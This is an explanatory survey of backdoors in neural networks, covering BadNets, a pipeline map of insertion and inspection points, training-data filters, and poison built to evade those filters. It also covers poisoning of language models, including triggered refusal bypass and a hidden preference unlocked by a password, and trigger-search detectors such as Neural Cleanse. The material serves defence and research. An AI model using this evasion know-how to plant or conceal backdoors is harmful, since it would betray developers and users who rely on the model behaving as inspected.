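# Detecting and removing neural-network backdoors in training data, trained models and compiled code

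## What a backdoor is and the points at which a model can be inspected

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends mostly on a large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program gives the right answers on a collection of examples. A backdoor is hidden behavior that someone has planted in the network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On clean inputs, which don't contain the trigger, the network works as its owner expects. Some researchers call backdoors "trojans".

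Most organizations don't build a neural network entirely by themselves. They take data from the web, download models that others have trained, rent computing power, and use outside software to compile the result to run on a phone or in a car. Each of these steps gives an outsider a chance to plant a backdoor. Most of them also leave behind a file that can be inspected, so defenders have to decide which files are worth examining and what to look for in them.

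### BadNets

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack that started this line of research. In its scenario, a user who cannot afford to train a network hires someone else to do it. The user specifies the architecture (the operations the network performs and how they connect), and the trainer sends back the weights. The user accepts the network if its accuracy reaches an agreed target on a set of labeled images that the trainer never sees.

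The first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits, and an ordinary network that reads those digits with 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. Gu and colleagues picked training images at random, made copies with the bright pixel, and labeled each copy with the wrong digit they wanted the network to give. They added the copies to the training set and retrained the network without changing its architecture.

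They did this for all 90 pairs of a true digit and a false one. On clean images, the backdoored network's error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the honest network's, and for some pairs it was slightly lower. On images with the bright pixel, it gave the attacker's digit at least 99.91% of the time. It had learned to read digits and, separately, to detect the pixel. In a variant where the trigger made the network read every digit as the next one up, the first layer contained filters (small blocks of weights that respond to local patterns) that seemed to detect only the trigger.

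The user's accuracy test could not catch this because the held-back images had no bright pixel in the corner. The test measured only how well the network read digits, and it read them very well. To find the backdoor, the user would have needed to test images with the trigger, and only the attacker knew what the trigger was.

Gu and colleagues then tested US traffic signs, using stickers about the size of a Post-it note as triggers. The backdoored networks classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs, depending on the sticker. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for the network without a backdoor and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the backdoored ones. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The backdoor still had an effect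 after they adapted a backdoored US network to a new task by retraining its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than its counterpart without a backdoor, but only 61.6% accurate when the trigger was present.

With a picture of a bomb as the trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, a drop that the averages hide. A user could have noticed it by comparing the network class by class with one that had no backdoor. But defenders cannot count on such clues. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of attacks on the training pipeline of an audio classifier, describes monitoring of overall accuracy as the most commonly deployed safeguard, and lists both it and class-by-class accuracy checks among the controls that miss backdoors.

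### Measuring attacks and detectors

Papers on backdoors often report the benign accuracy decrease and the attack success rate. Suppose a classifier without a backdoor labels 950 of 1,000 clean test images correctly, and a backdoored version labels 931 correctly. The benign accuracy decrease is 19 out of 950, or 2%. If the trigger is then added to 200 images that do not belong to the attacker's chosen class, and the backdoored version assigns 190 of them to that class, the attack success rate is 95%.

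Some papers give the accuracy loss in percentage points (1.9 in this example) rather than as a relative loss. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022), a paper about backdoors that a compiler inserts, uses the relative loss. Its worst figure for BadNets is 13.6%, for a fall from 88.3% to 76.3% on speed-limit signs. *ImpNet* also warns that comparisons between attacks need some caution, since each paper uses its own models, data and triggers.

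A detector's false-positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags as backdoored. If it flags 8 of 100 clean models, the rate is 8%. Whether that is tolerable depends on how rare backdoors are. If 10 of 1,000 models have backdoors and the detector finds all 10, it will also flag about 79 of the 990 clean models, so roughly eight in nine alarms will be false.

False alarms are also a problem in practice. The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a multi-year program, TrojAI, in which teams competed to find backdoors in trained models. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes false positives as a major issue throughout. A badly trained network that keeps confusing two classes can look much like a network with a backdoor. So can a network without a backdoor when it is given an adversarial example, an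 input altered specifically to fool it. About half of the program's 19,264 models contained backdoors, presumably a far higher share than a buyer would encounter, so a detector that did well in the program could still overwhelm a buyer with false alarms.

Most detectors give each model a suspicion score, and the user must choose the score at which to raise an alarm. TrojAI eventually ranked detectors by ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on this choice. It is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector reaches 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

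### From photographs to machine code

To build a classifier that recognizes animals in photographs on a phone, for example, developers start with labeled photographs. They discard the useless and mislabeled ones and divide the rest into training and test images. Software then rotates the training images or shifts their colors for variety, and groups them into batches, the small sets that the training procedure handles one at a time.

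Meanwhile, somebody writes the architecture, usually as code in a framework such as PyTorch. This code defines how many layers there are, what each one computes and where its output goes. Training starts from initial weights, adjusts them batch by batch and produces a file of trained weights, often many millions of them. The model can then run without the photographs, and a customer may never see them.

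A phone has limited memory, so the developers may quantize the weights, which means storing each one at lower numerical precision. They typically replace 32-bit decimals with 8-bit whole numbers, which take a quarter of the space and usually make the model run faster. The rounding changes nearly every weight slightly.

The last big step is compilation. A deep learning compiler takes the architecture and the weights and produces optimized code for a particular type of chip. Clifford and colleagues distinguish three intermediate representations, which are forms the model takes between the original description and machine code. The graph representation describes which operations the model performs and how data flows between them. The operator representation is closer to machine code and specifies memory allocation and which calculations run in parallel. The backend representation uses the language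 of the target hardware's tools, such as CUDA for Nvidia's graphics chips. At each level the compiler may rearrange or merge operations to save time.

Some compilers then produce a single file of machine code for the whole model, which engineers call ahead-of-time compilation. Others keep the graph as a readable file and compile only the individual operations, and a program called the runtime runs the graph on the device. An inspector will find it much harder to reconstruct the original graph from a single file of machine code.

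### The pipeline map

Clifford and colleagues mapped this whole process, marking 24 insertion points (A to X), where an attacker could add a backdoor, and 24 inspection points (1 to 24), where a defender could look for one. Some items are both, such as the trained weights, which are insertion point P and inspection point 16. The points fall into about six stages.

| Stage | Insertion points | Inspection points | What there is to inspect | Attacks on the map |
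|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A–F | 1–7 | Collected, cleaned, divided, preprocessed and batched examples | BadNets (A); reordering of the training data (F) |
| Architecture | G | 8–9 | Layer settings; the model's source code | Architectural backdoors (G) |
| Training and weights | M–R | 14–17 | Initial weights, training settings, trained weights, quantized weights | Direct editing of weights (P) |
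| Compiler | H–L | 10–13 | The compiler's source code; the three intermediate representations | ImpNet (I) |
| Deployed program | S–W | 18–22 | Hardware, runtime, runtime graph, machine code, operating system | DeepPayload, which alters the compiled file (V); Subnet Replacement, which alters weights through the operating system (W) |
| Inputs and outputs | X | 23–24 | The inputs; the model as a black box | Adversarial examples (X) |

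Two more attacks on the map each need two insertion points. One kind of quantization backdoor requires control of both the data and the training (A and O), and TrojanNet changes both the architecture and the weights (G and P). Adversarial examples are the only attack on the map that plants nothing, because they work on models that have not been tampered with.

Clifford and colleagues grade each of these ten attacks at the inspection points. The backdoor may be absent, detectable, detectable in theory but difficult to find in practice, present but undetectable, or present but detectable only at a later point. They meant the map to grow as new attacks appeared and invited other researchers to contribute to an online version, but their poster dated April 5, 2024 has the same labels and ten attacks as the 2022 version. They acknowledge that the map also leaves out the compilation done for training,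 which an attacker could exploit too.

Surveys often use a coarser division. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) divides backdoors into those in the data, the weights and the architecture, and counts compiler backdoors as architectural. This grouping makes sense from the attacker's side, because in both cases the attacker adds operations to the model. But the two differ for an inspector, who can see a backdoor in the architecture by reading the model's source code but cannot see one there that the compiler adds.

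### Four tasks, and what the defender has to work with

People use "defense" for at least four tasks. Detection is checking whether a model has a backdoor, and trigger recovery is finding the pattern that activates it. Removal is changing the model so that the trigger stops working, and prevention is keeping the backdoor from getting in. Success at one task does not guarantee success at another, and the tasks require different materials.

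Whoever acquires a model usually has to check it for backdoors. TrojAI concentrated on finished models because, as Reese and colleagues explain, organizations that obtain models from vendors or public repositories can often see little or none of the training data. They then have only the weights, the architecture and perhaps a few clean examples, so they can't use some well-known methods. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) points out that detectors that look for unusual clusters among the training examples need the poisoned dataset itself.

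Defenders often use trigger recovery to detect backdoors. They search for a pattern that would produce the suspicious behavior and judge the model by what they find. Neural Cleanse, an early method of this kind, needs the model and a small set of correctly labeled examples. But finding a pattern that fools the model does not prove that anyone planted it, because networks without backdoors also have such weaknesses.

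*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) makes a common assumption about removal, that the defender has the weights and a small dataset resembling the training data. A defender can attempt removal without first detecting a backdoor, but Reese and colleagues say that removal always reduces accuracy on clean inputs, so a buyer who treats a clean model makes it less accurate for no benefit. TrojAI scored removal by fidelity, the fraction of the attack success rate eliminated multiplied by the fraction of clean accuracy kept. If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 95% to 19% and keeps 95% of the accuracy, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. A repair that eliminates 95% of the attack success rate but keeps only 80% of the accuracy gets the same score, although many users would strongly prefer one to the other.

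Preventing a backdoor requires control over how the model is made. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) distinguishes a defender who trains the model, and so has the data and the training algorithm, from one who receives the finished model. Only the defender who trains the model can keep poisoned examples out, though Reese and colleagues consider it practically impossible to validate every example in the web-scale datasets that modern systems require. That defender also has to trust the compiler.

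Inspection also depends on how much access the defender has to the model. A defender with black-box access can only send inputs and observe outputs, while one with white-box access can also read the model's full description. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) adds a gray-box category for partial access, such as some of the weights or a substitute model. The paper's black-box method detects triggers in inputs as they arrive and removes them, which may protect the user but leaves the backdoor in the model.

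The term "white-box" can mislead because it describes access at only one stage. Someone with all of a trained model's weights and its complete architecture has white-box access to that model, but may know nothing about the compiler that will process it next. Someone who receives only the compiled file can run it as a black box or try to reverse-engineer the machine code.

### The claim about where backdoors can be found

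Clifford and colleagues conclude from their map that some backdoors "can only be reliably detected at the stage where they are inserted" and are very difficult to remove at any other stage. If they are right, better detectors for trained weights will not be enough. Ross Anderson, one of the five researchers, stated the practical lesson in a comment reproduced by Schneier (2022) in *Inserting a Backdoor into a Machine-Learning System*: "you need to assure the provenance of the whole chain". Provenance here means verifiable evidence of what a model was made from and by which steps, and that nothing changed afterwards.

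Part of the claim is true by definition, since nobody can find a backdoor in the training data if the compiler has yet to add it. The claim about later stages needs evidence, because a backdoor added during compilation is still there in the machine code and the running program, where a defender can look for it. Looking there may not work, because an attacker may choose a trigger that nobody could plausibly guess, which defeats black-box testing, and machine code is hard to read. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, reaches a related view about attacks that corrupt a model's parameters directly, for instance by flipping bits. The survey recommends checking the parameters, their provenance and the hardware, because inspecting inputs is not enough against these attacks.

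The claim is limited to "some" backdoors because it cannot hold for all of them. BadNets enters through the training data, yet Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the trained traffic-sign network that became active only when the trigger was present. They knew the trigger, so they could compare the network's activity with and without it, which a defender usually cannot do. To refute the claim for a particular backdoor, someone would have to find it at a later inspection point without knowing the trigger, using a method that does not also flag a large share of clean models.

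## Finding poisoned examples in the training data

A defender who has the training data can look for the poisoned examples, meaning those that taught the network its backdoor. In Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign data, a person could recognize each one because it showed a stop sign with a sticker but was labeled as a speed limit. Checking millions of images by hand is impractical, though, and software that compares raw pixels often misses the pattern. The best-known filters therefore train a network on the suspect data first, then examine how that network represents each example.

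As an input passes through a network, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The list from one of the last layers is the input's feature representation. When the "speed limit" class is poisoned, the network learns to assign it both to speed-limit signs and to stop signs with a sticker. The filters work only if these two kinds of image produce noticeably different representations, an assumption known as latent separability.

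### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, turned this idea into a procedure that needs no trusted data. They train a network on the untrusted dataset, run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer. For each class, they then compress each example's activations to ten numbers and use the k-means algorithm to divide the examples into two groups.

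K-means produces two groups whether or not the class contains poison, so the defender still has to decide whether either group is poisoned. The quickest check is size. If the attacker can have poisoned at most 15% of a class, a group much larger than that is probably clean. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, although the most uneven split was 70/30. The defender can also compute a silhouette score, which measures how well the two groups separate. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, but one poisoned class of traffic signs scored 0.09, the same as its clean version. Their most reliable check was to retrain the network without the suspicious group and then use the new network to classify that group. If it classifies most of the examples labeled as speed-limit signs as stop signs, the group is poisoned. This check requires an extra training run.

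On handwritten digits with 10% of the examples poisoned, clustering a trained network's activations sorted 99.97% of the examples correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. Activation clustering also found all the poison in a set of traffic signs and a set of movie reviews. In the reviews, the trigger was a made-up signature at the end of positive reviews labeled as negative. So this sort of backdoor is easier to see in a trained network's activations, one stage after the attacker inserts it, than in the data itself.

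### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each example its own score instead of dividing the class into groups. After training a network on the suspect data, they do the following for each class:

1. Compute the average feature representation and subtract it from every example's representation. This is called centering.
2. Find the direction in which the centered representations vary most. In linear algebra, this is the top singular vector of the matrix that has the centered representations as its rows.
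3. Project each centered representation onto that direction and square the result. If R(x) is the representation of example x, R̄ the class average and v the direction, the score is ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
4. Drop the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have poisoned by the defender's estimate.

They then retrain the network from scratch on what is left.

Suppose a class has ten examples, two of them poisoned, and each representation consists of only two numbers. The average is (5, 3).

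| Examples | Representations | After centering | Score of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (6, 1) and (4, 1) | (1, −2) and (−1, −2) | 4 |
| Clean | (6, 2) and (4, 2) | (1, −1) and (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Clean | (7, 2) and (3, 2) | (2, −1) and (−2, −1) | 1 |
| Clean | (6, 3) and (4, 3) | (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Poisoned | (5, 7) and (5, 7) | (0, 4) and (0, 4) | 16 |

After centering, the squares of the first numbers add up to 14 and those of the second numbers to 44. The products of the two numbers add up to zero, so the direction of greatest variation lies along the second number, v = (0, 1), and each example's score is the square of its second number. A defender who expects at most two poisoned examples drops the top three, which removes both poisoned examples and one clean example with a score of 4. In a real network, the direction usually mixes many numbers. If v were (0.6, 0.8), the projection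 of the first example would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1, and its score would be 1.

Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the two groups almost completely if the squared distance between the groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. In the example, the squared distance is 25 and the guarantee requires 6 × 1.75 / 0.2 = 52.5, so the filter can succeed even where the proof does not apply. Halving the poisoned share doubles the squared distance required for the guarantee, which suggests why rare poison is harder to find.

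The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. In the filter's worst reported case, the researchers added 250 poisoned airplanes labeled as birds, and the attack success rate before filtering was 74.2%. The filter missed 57 of them, but after retraining the rate fell to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned examples. In the other main tests, the filter missed 24 or fewer, and often none. A filter evidently doesn't have to catch every poisoned example, because those left may be too few for the network to learn the backdoor.

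### When ordinary variation hides the poison

The spectral filter checks only the direction of greatest variation, so it can miss poison that lies in another. In the example above, suppose the clean examples differed three times as much in the first number. The squares of the first numbers would then add up to 126, and the filter would score each example by its first number alone. The poisoned examples have a 0 there, so the filter would drop three clean examples and keep both poisoned ones.

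In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) observed this failure on CIFAR-10 with a one-pixel trigger. The spectral filter removed the backdoor completely with 512 or more poisoned images but failed with 64 to 256. In that range it threw out clean images, and the retrained network was more vulnerable to the trigger than one trained without any filter.

The SPECTRE filter first estimates the average and spread of the clean data, using statistics that a small share of outliers can't distort much. It then rescales the representations so that the clean data vary equally in every direction. In the modified example, this puts every clean example within about 1.5 units of the clean average on each number, while the poisoned ones are about 7 units away on the second number. A scoring formula that takes several directions into account then picks out the poisoned examples.

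Estimating the spread of the representations is difficult because, in Hayase and colleagues' experiments, each one had 4,096 numbers and a class had only 5,000 images. SPECTRE therefore has to compress the representations first. Too little compression can ruin the result, and compressing to 60 numbers made the filter fail completely in one test.

An attacker can also make poisoned examples harder to separate from clean ones. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) planted a backdoor that worked only on images from a chosen class. They did this by adding images from other classes that had the trigger but kept their correct labels, so the network had to consider the trigger together with the rest of the image. They contaminated 2.1% of a traffic-sign dataset. The trigger then fooled the network on 97% of images from the chosen class and only 12.1% of images from other classes.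 Simple clustering could no longer separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

SCAn is a filter that compares classes with each other. It assumes that ordinary variation, such as lighting or pose, is much the same in every class. SCAn estimates this variation from the whole dataset and tests whether any class fits better as a mixture of two groups than as one. The assumption suits faces and traffic signs, but seems less safe for a class as varied as "vehicles". SCAn also needs some clean data, equal in size to 1% to 10% of the training set in the experiments.

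### Poison designed to blend in

In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attacker who controls only the data could defeat all these filters. They too gave some triggered images their correct labels, but drew those images from every class. They also used a weaker trigger in the training data than in the attack. A network trained on this data cannot rely on the trigger alone to predict the attacker's class, so the trigger dominates the representation much less.

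They tested the filters on CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabeled examples. The table gives the percentage of these that each filter removed, for three older attacks and for the two that Qi and colleagues designed.

| Filter | BadNets | Blended-in trigger | Tang and colleagues' attack | New attack, blended | New attack, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 100.0 | 0.0 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
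| Spectral signatures | 98.0 | 53.8 | 62.9 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| SCAn | 99.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SPECTRE | 100.0 | 96.4 | 100.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 |

The new attacks still succeeded 69.0% and 94.8% of the time after SPECTRE had cleaned the data and the researchers had retrained the network. An earlier attack had also evaded this kind of filter. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test of spectral signatures in which the researchers told the filter which class contained the poison. Of the 800 images, 100 were poisoned and the filter could flag 135, but for most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned ones.

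Making the poison blend in weakens the attack. Without any defense, the new blended attack succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the ordinary version. The attacker also has to limit the number of mislabeled examples, because the filters caught far more of the poison when Qi and colleagues used 1,000 of them. When the researchers used their knowledge of which examples were poisoned to draw the best possible boundary, the poisoned and clean examples still differed somewhat, so a better filter might find this poison.

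### Can a filter tell a trigger from an ordinary feature?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue more generally against such filters in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. Statistical methods for finding planted data points rely on knowing what the clean data look like, for instance that they follow a bell curve, but nobody has such a description of photographs. The researchers argue that without one, a trigger is just another feature of the data, like a hat or a patch of grass, and no method can single it out in general.

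They support this with two demonstrations on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. In the first, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures without changing the labels. The network learned to associate hats with cats, so adding a hat to a picture of something else made it more likely to answer "cat". The poisoned pictures would raise little suspicion, since each one showed a cat and was labeled "cat". In the second, they left the data unchanged and found that adding a tennis ball to a picture was enough to make an ordinary network answer "tennis ball". Anyone can therefore use the ball as a trigger, even though nobody planted it.

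Every filter relies on an assumption that an attacker can try to violate. Activation clustering and spectral signatures rely on the network representing poisoned and clean examples separately, but Qi and colleagues designed attacks that avoid this separation. Other methods work on the assumption that the trigger is small, but it can be a larger object, such as a hat. Others rely on poisoned examples not helping the network with clean inputs, but correctly labeled poisoned examples can help.

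Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much the network's output on examples with that feature changes when one more such example is added to the training set. They reason that a stronger feature would make a better trigger, and a filter would then have no basis for selecting the planted one. To estimate feature strengths, they trained 100,000 small networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 for each attack they tested.

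In all eight tests, removing the examples with the highest scores restored accuracy on triggered images to between 83% and 85%, from 10.7% in one case. A rival method by Jin and colleagues did slightly better in six of the tests but much worse in one. In another test, the assumption failed at first because so much of the data was poisoned that one more example made no difference. The researchers fixed this by training on smaller parts of the data, but they diagnosed the problem by looking at the examples they knew to be poisoned, which a defender could not do.

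Their comparison also shows how much a filter's performance depends on the setup. Against a standard attack with mislabeled images, SPECTRE raised accuracy on triggered images only from 19.9% to 20.2%, although Qi and colleagues had found it nearly perfect against such attacks.

The argument rules out a filter that finds every possible trigger from the examples and labels alone. But if an attacker labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, a person can still see that the label is wrong, regardless of the statistics. A defender may also have information that isn't in the images, such as who supplied them.

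A network that a tennis ball can fool is unsafe whether or not anyone planted the weakness, so it makes sense to look for such weaknesses in the finished model. Filtering the training data is a poor remedy for them, because deleting every picture of a tennis ball would leave the network unable to recognize tennis balls. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) also found triggers that work on networks nobody had poisoned. Activation clustering could not distinguish sets of images that included these triggers from clean sets, and it rated many of the clean sets as more suspicious.

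### A few hundred documents

Language models learn from text collected across the web, where an attacker can publish almost anything. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a certain percentage of the text, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

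The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per weight, a standard ratio, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text and repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

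The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, or about one document in 620,000 if all the documents were of similar length.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

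A filter would have to catch about 150 of 250 poisoned documents to leave about 100, the number that failed to create a backdoor. If an attacker planted 2,500, the filter would have to catch 96%. But this poison should be relatively easy to find, since each document contained hundreds of random tokens. The study did not test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that companies normally apply, and further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor that switched the model's language. The study also provides little evidence about how many documents a more complicated behavior would need. Poisoning can do more harm than making a model produce gibberish. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft account of attacks on coding agents, that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker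 runs programs on someone else's computer.

### Poison that a fully informed filter misses

Draganov, Dur and colleagues tested filters on much subtler poison in *Phantom Transfer* (2026). They instructed one language model, the teacher, to love a certain target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer 52,000 ordinary prompts concisely. They then deleted every answer that matched one of about 100 search patterns or that another model flagged as showing any sign of this affection. What remained looked like a dataset for teaching brevity. In one example, the prompt requests a temperature in Fahrenheit and the answer is "59°". Other models trained on this data still started to name the target as their favorite.

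The researchers tried 11 defenses on the data, and none of them reliably stopped the attack. In one, they told a language model exactly how the attack worked and what its target was, and asked it to remove suspicious examples. In another, a model paraphrased every answer. They also trained a classifier on examples labeled as clean or as poisoned for one of four targets, but it was right only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The strongest defenses also failed to stop a version of the attack in which the preference appeared only after a password.

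This does not show that filtering fails in general. In the main experiments, the entire dataset was poisoned, so deleting some examples could not lower the poisoned share. That share mattered, since 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps because clean text rarely contradicts an explicit trigger phrase but easily dilutes a faint preference. A developer who mixed the dataset with plenty of clean data might therefore weaken the attack considerably.

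The other reason is that Draganov and colleagues applied three of the 11 defenses (activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE) to representations from a general-purpose text encoder. The original methods use representations from the network trained on the poisoned data, and Tran and colleagues had found that this training amplifies the signal. The experiment therefore shows that these methods miss the poison when they use an outside encoder, but not whether the trained model represents poisoned and clean text differently.

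### Deleting, relabeling and voting

Once a filter has flagged suspicious examples, the simplest remedy is to delete them and retrain from scratch. Chen and colleagues repaired their digit classifier faster by giving the poisoned images their correct labels and continuing training on those images alone. This took 14 passes through the relabeled images, compared with 80 passes through the full dataset to train a new network. The error rate on a mixture of clean and triggered images fell from about a third to at most 1.6% for any digit. Relabeling only works if the defender can identify the true classes.

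Filtering can also lower accuracy even if the data contains no poisoned examples. When Qi and colleagues ran the spectral filter on clean CIFAR-10 data, it discarded 15% of the images, and accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.9%. SPECTRE discarded 1.5%, and accuracy fell by 0.4 points. For a large language model, the extra computation is likely to be a bigger drawback than the lost accuracy, because a filter that needs a trained network requires the developer to train the model twice.

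Developers can also limit the effect of poisoned examples without identifying them. They divide the data into many separate parts, train a model on each and take a majority vote. Suppose 70 of 100 models classify an image as a stop sign and 30 as a speed-limit sign. Each added example goes into only one part, so it can change only one vote. Any 19 added examples could at worst reduce the result to 51 against 49, so the answer for that image is guaranteed to stay the same, whatever the trigger is and however normal the examples look. Developers therefore don't have to tell a trigger from a natural feature.

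However, each of the 100 models learns from only 1% of the data and may hardly ever see a rare kind of sign. Khaddaj and colleagues, discussing a voting method by Levine and Feizi, report that this approach significantly lowers accuracy and can guarantee results against only very few poisoned examples. By the same arithmetic, a guarantee against 250 added documents would need at least 501 models that all agreed, each trained on about 0.2% of the data.

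### Attacks that leave every example clean

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by changing the order of clean training examples. Training adjusts the weights after each batch, so the result depends on the order of the batches. For example, if a model has a single weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each example's target, targets of 0 and then 10 leave the weight at 5, while the reverse order leaves it at 2.5. An attacker who controls the order can look for sequences of clean examples that move the weights much as poisoned examples would. Clifford and colleagues place this reordering attack at insertion point F, after the data has been collected and cleaned. Inspecting the examples won't reveal the attack, because only their order has changed.

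The attacker may instead alter the code that computes the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. The altered code can add the trigger to copies of the images during training and reward the network for giving the attacker's answer. These poisoned images exist only briefly in memory, so the stored dataset stays clean. If the defender used trusted code to train the network that activation clustering and spectral signatures rely on, those methods would miss the backdoor too, because that network would not contain it. The defender could then keep the new network and discard the one the attacker trained.

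A defender who cannot retrain the model needs evidence of how it was originally trained. Checking that the trainer followed the agreed procedure may not be enough, because an attacker can also plant a backdoor by tampering with the random numbers used in training, as *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows.

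## Finding a backdoor in a trained model's weights

A buyer without the training data can still study a model's weights or run the model on chosen inputs. The weights are hard to interpret because a network spreads much of what it has learned across many of them. One of the best-known early methods therefore runs the model to try to identify the trigger.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

For each class, *Neural Cleanse* finds the smallest change that makes the network assign every image to that class. It then checks whether one class needs a much smaller change than the rest, which suggests a backdoor. Making a clean network classify every traffic sign as a speed limit sign normally requires altering a large part of each picture, whereas a small sticker is enough if the network has a backdoor for that class.

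The change consists of a pattern Δ, which gives a color for every pixel, and a mask m, which gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1. Applying them to an image x produces

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where the mask is 0 the original pixel stays, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. For a suspected class y, an optimizer looks for the mask and pattern that minimize

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images. Here f(x′) is the network's answer, ℓ measures how far that answer is from y, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels covered. The procedure adjusts the weighting λ as it runs, so that the mask stays small but more than 99% of the images still end up in class y.

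An outlier test then compares the sizes of the masks. Suppose the masks for seven classes have sizes 20, 62, 66, 70, 72, 78 and 82. The median is 70, and the distances from it are 50, 8, 4, 0, 2, 8 and 12. The median of those distances is 8, which the test multiplies by a standard constant, 1.4826, to get 11.9. Each class's anomaly index is its distance divided by 11.9, which gives 4.2 for the smallest mask and about 1 or less for the others. The method flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

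In the main experiments, six backdoored networks that recognized digits, traffic signs or faces all had an index above 3, while their clean versions all stayed below 2. Four of the six backdoors came from poisoned training data. The method found them in the finished networks without knowing the trigger, so this kind of backdoor can be detected after training. But six clean networks are too few to establish a false-positive rate.

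The search can be slow because it is repeated for every class. Searching a face recognizer with 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours on one graphics card, and a full analysis of the most complicated models could take up to 17 days. Stopping each search early and finishing only those for the most suspicious classes reduces the time considerably.

### Triggers that the search misses

The outlier test fails if the trigger is large, because the backdoored class then needs a mask about as big as those of the other classes. On 32-by-32-pixel images of traffic signs, the test stopped working once the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. The limit was 18% of the image for handwritten digits but 39% for the face recognizer, because clean classes tend to need larger masks in networks with more classes.

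Planting many backdoors also defeats the test, because small masks are then no longer unusual. On traffic signs, the test failed when more than 8 of the 43 classes had a backdoor. The search still found smaller masks for all the backdoored classes than for the clean ones, so a person looking at the recovered patterns could have recognized the triggers. If several triggers lead to the same class, a single run of the search is likely to find only one of them.

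Finding a trigger that works only on images from one class, such as the one Tang and colleagues designed, requires a separate search for each ordered pair of classes. For 43 classes, that means 1,806 searches instead of 43. The pairwise search succeeded on a digit classifier with one such backdoor.

The search also assumes that the trigger is a fixed pattern covering part of the picture. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out that such methods miss other triggers, such as a change in the picture's overall style. In *MM-BD*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) found that Neural Cleanse reliably detected patches but failed on even a tiny trigger of another form, a slight change to the color of a single pixel.

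### Detectors that do not reconstruct the trigger

MM-BD, the detector that Wang, Xiang and colleagues propose, needs no clean images and makes no assumption about the trigger's form. A classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. For each class, MM-BD starts from random pixels and adjusts them to make that class's score exceed every other score by as much as possible. If one class reaches a far larger margin than the others, MM-BD reports it as the attacker's target.

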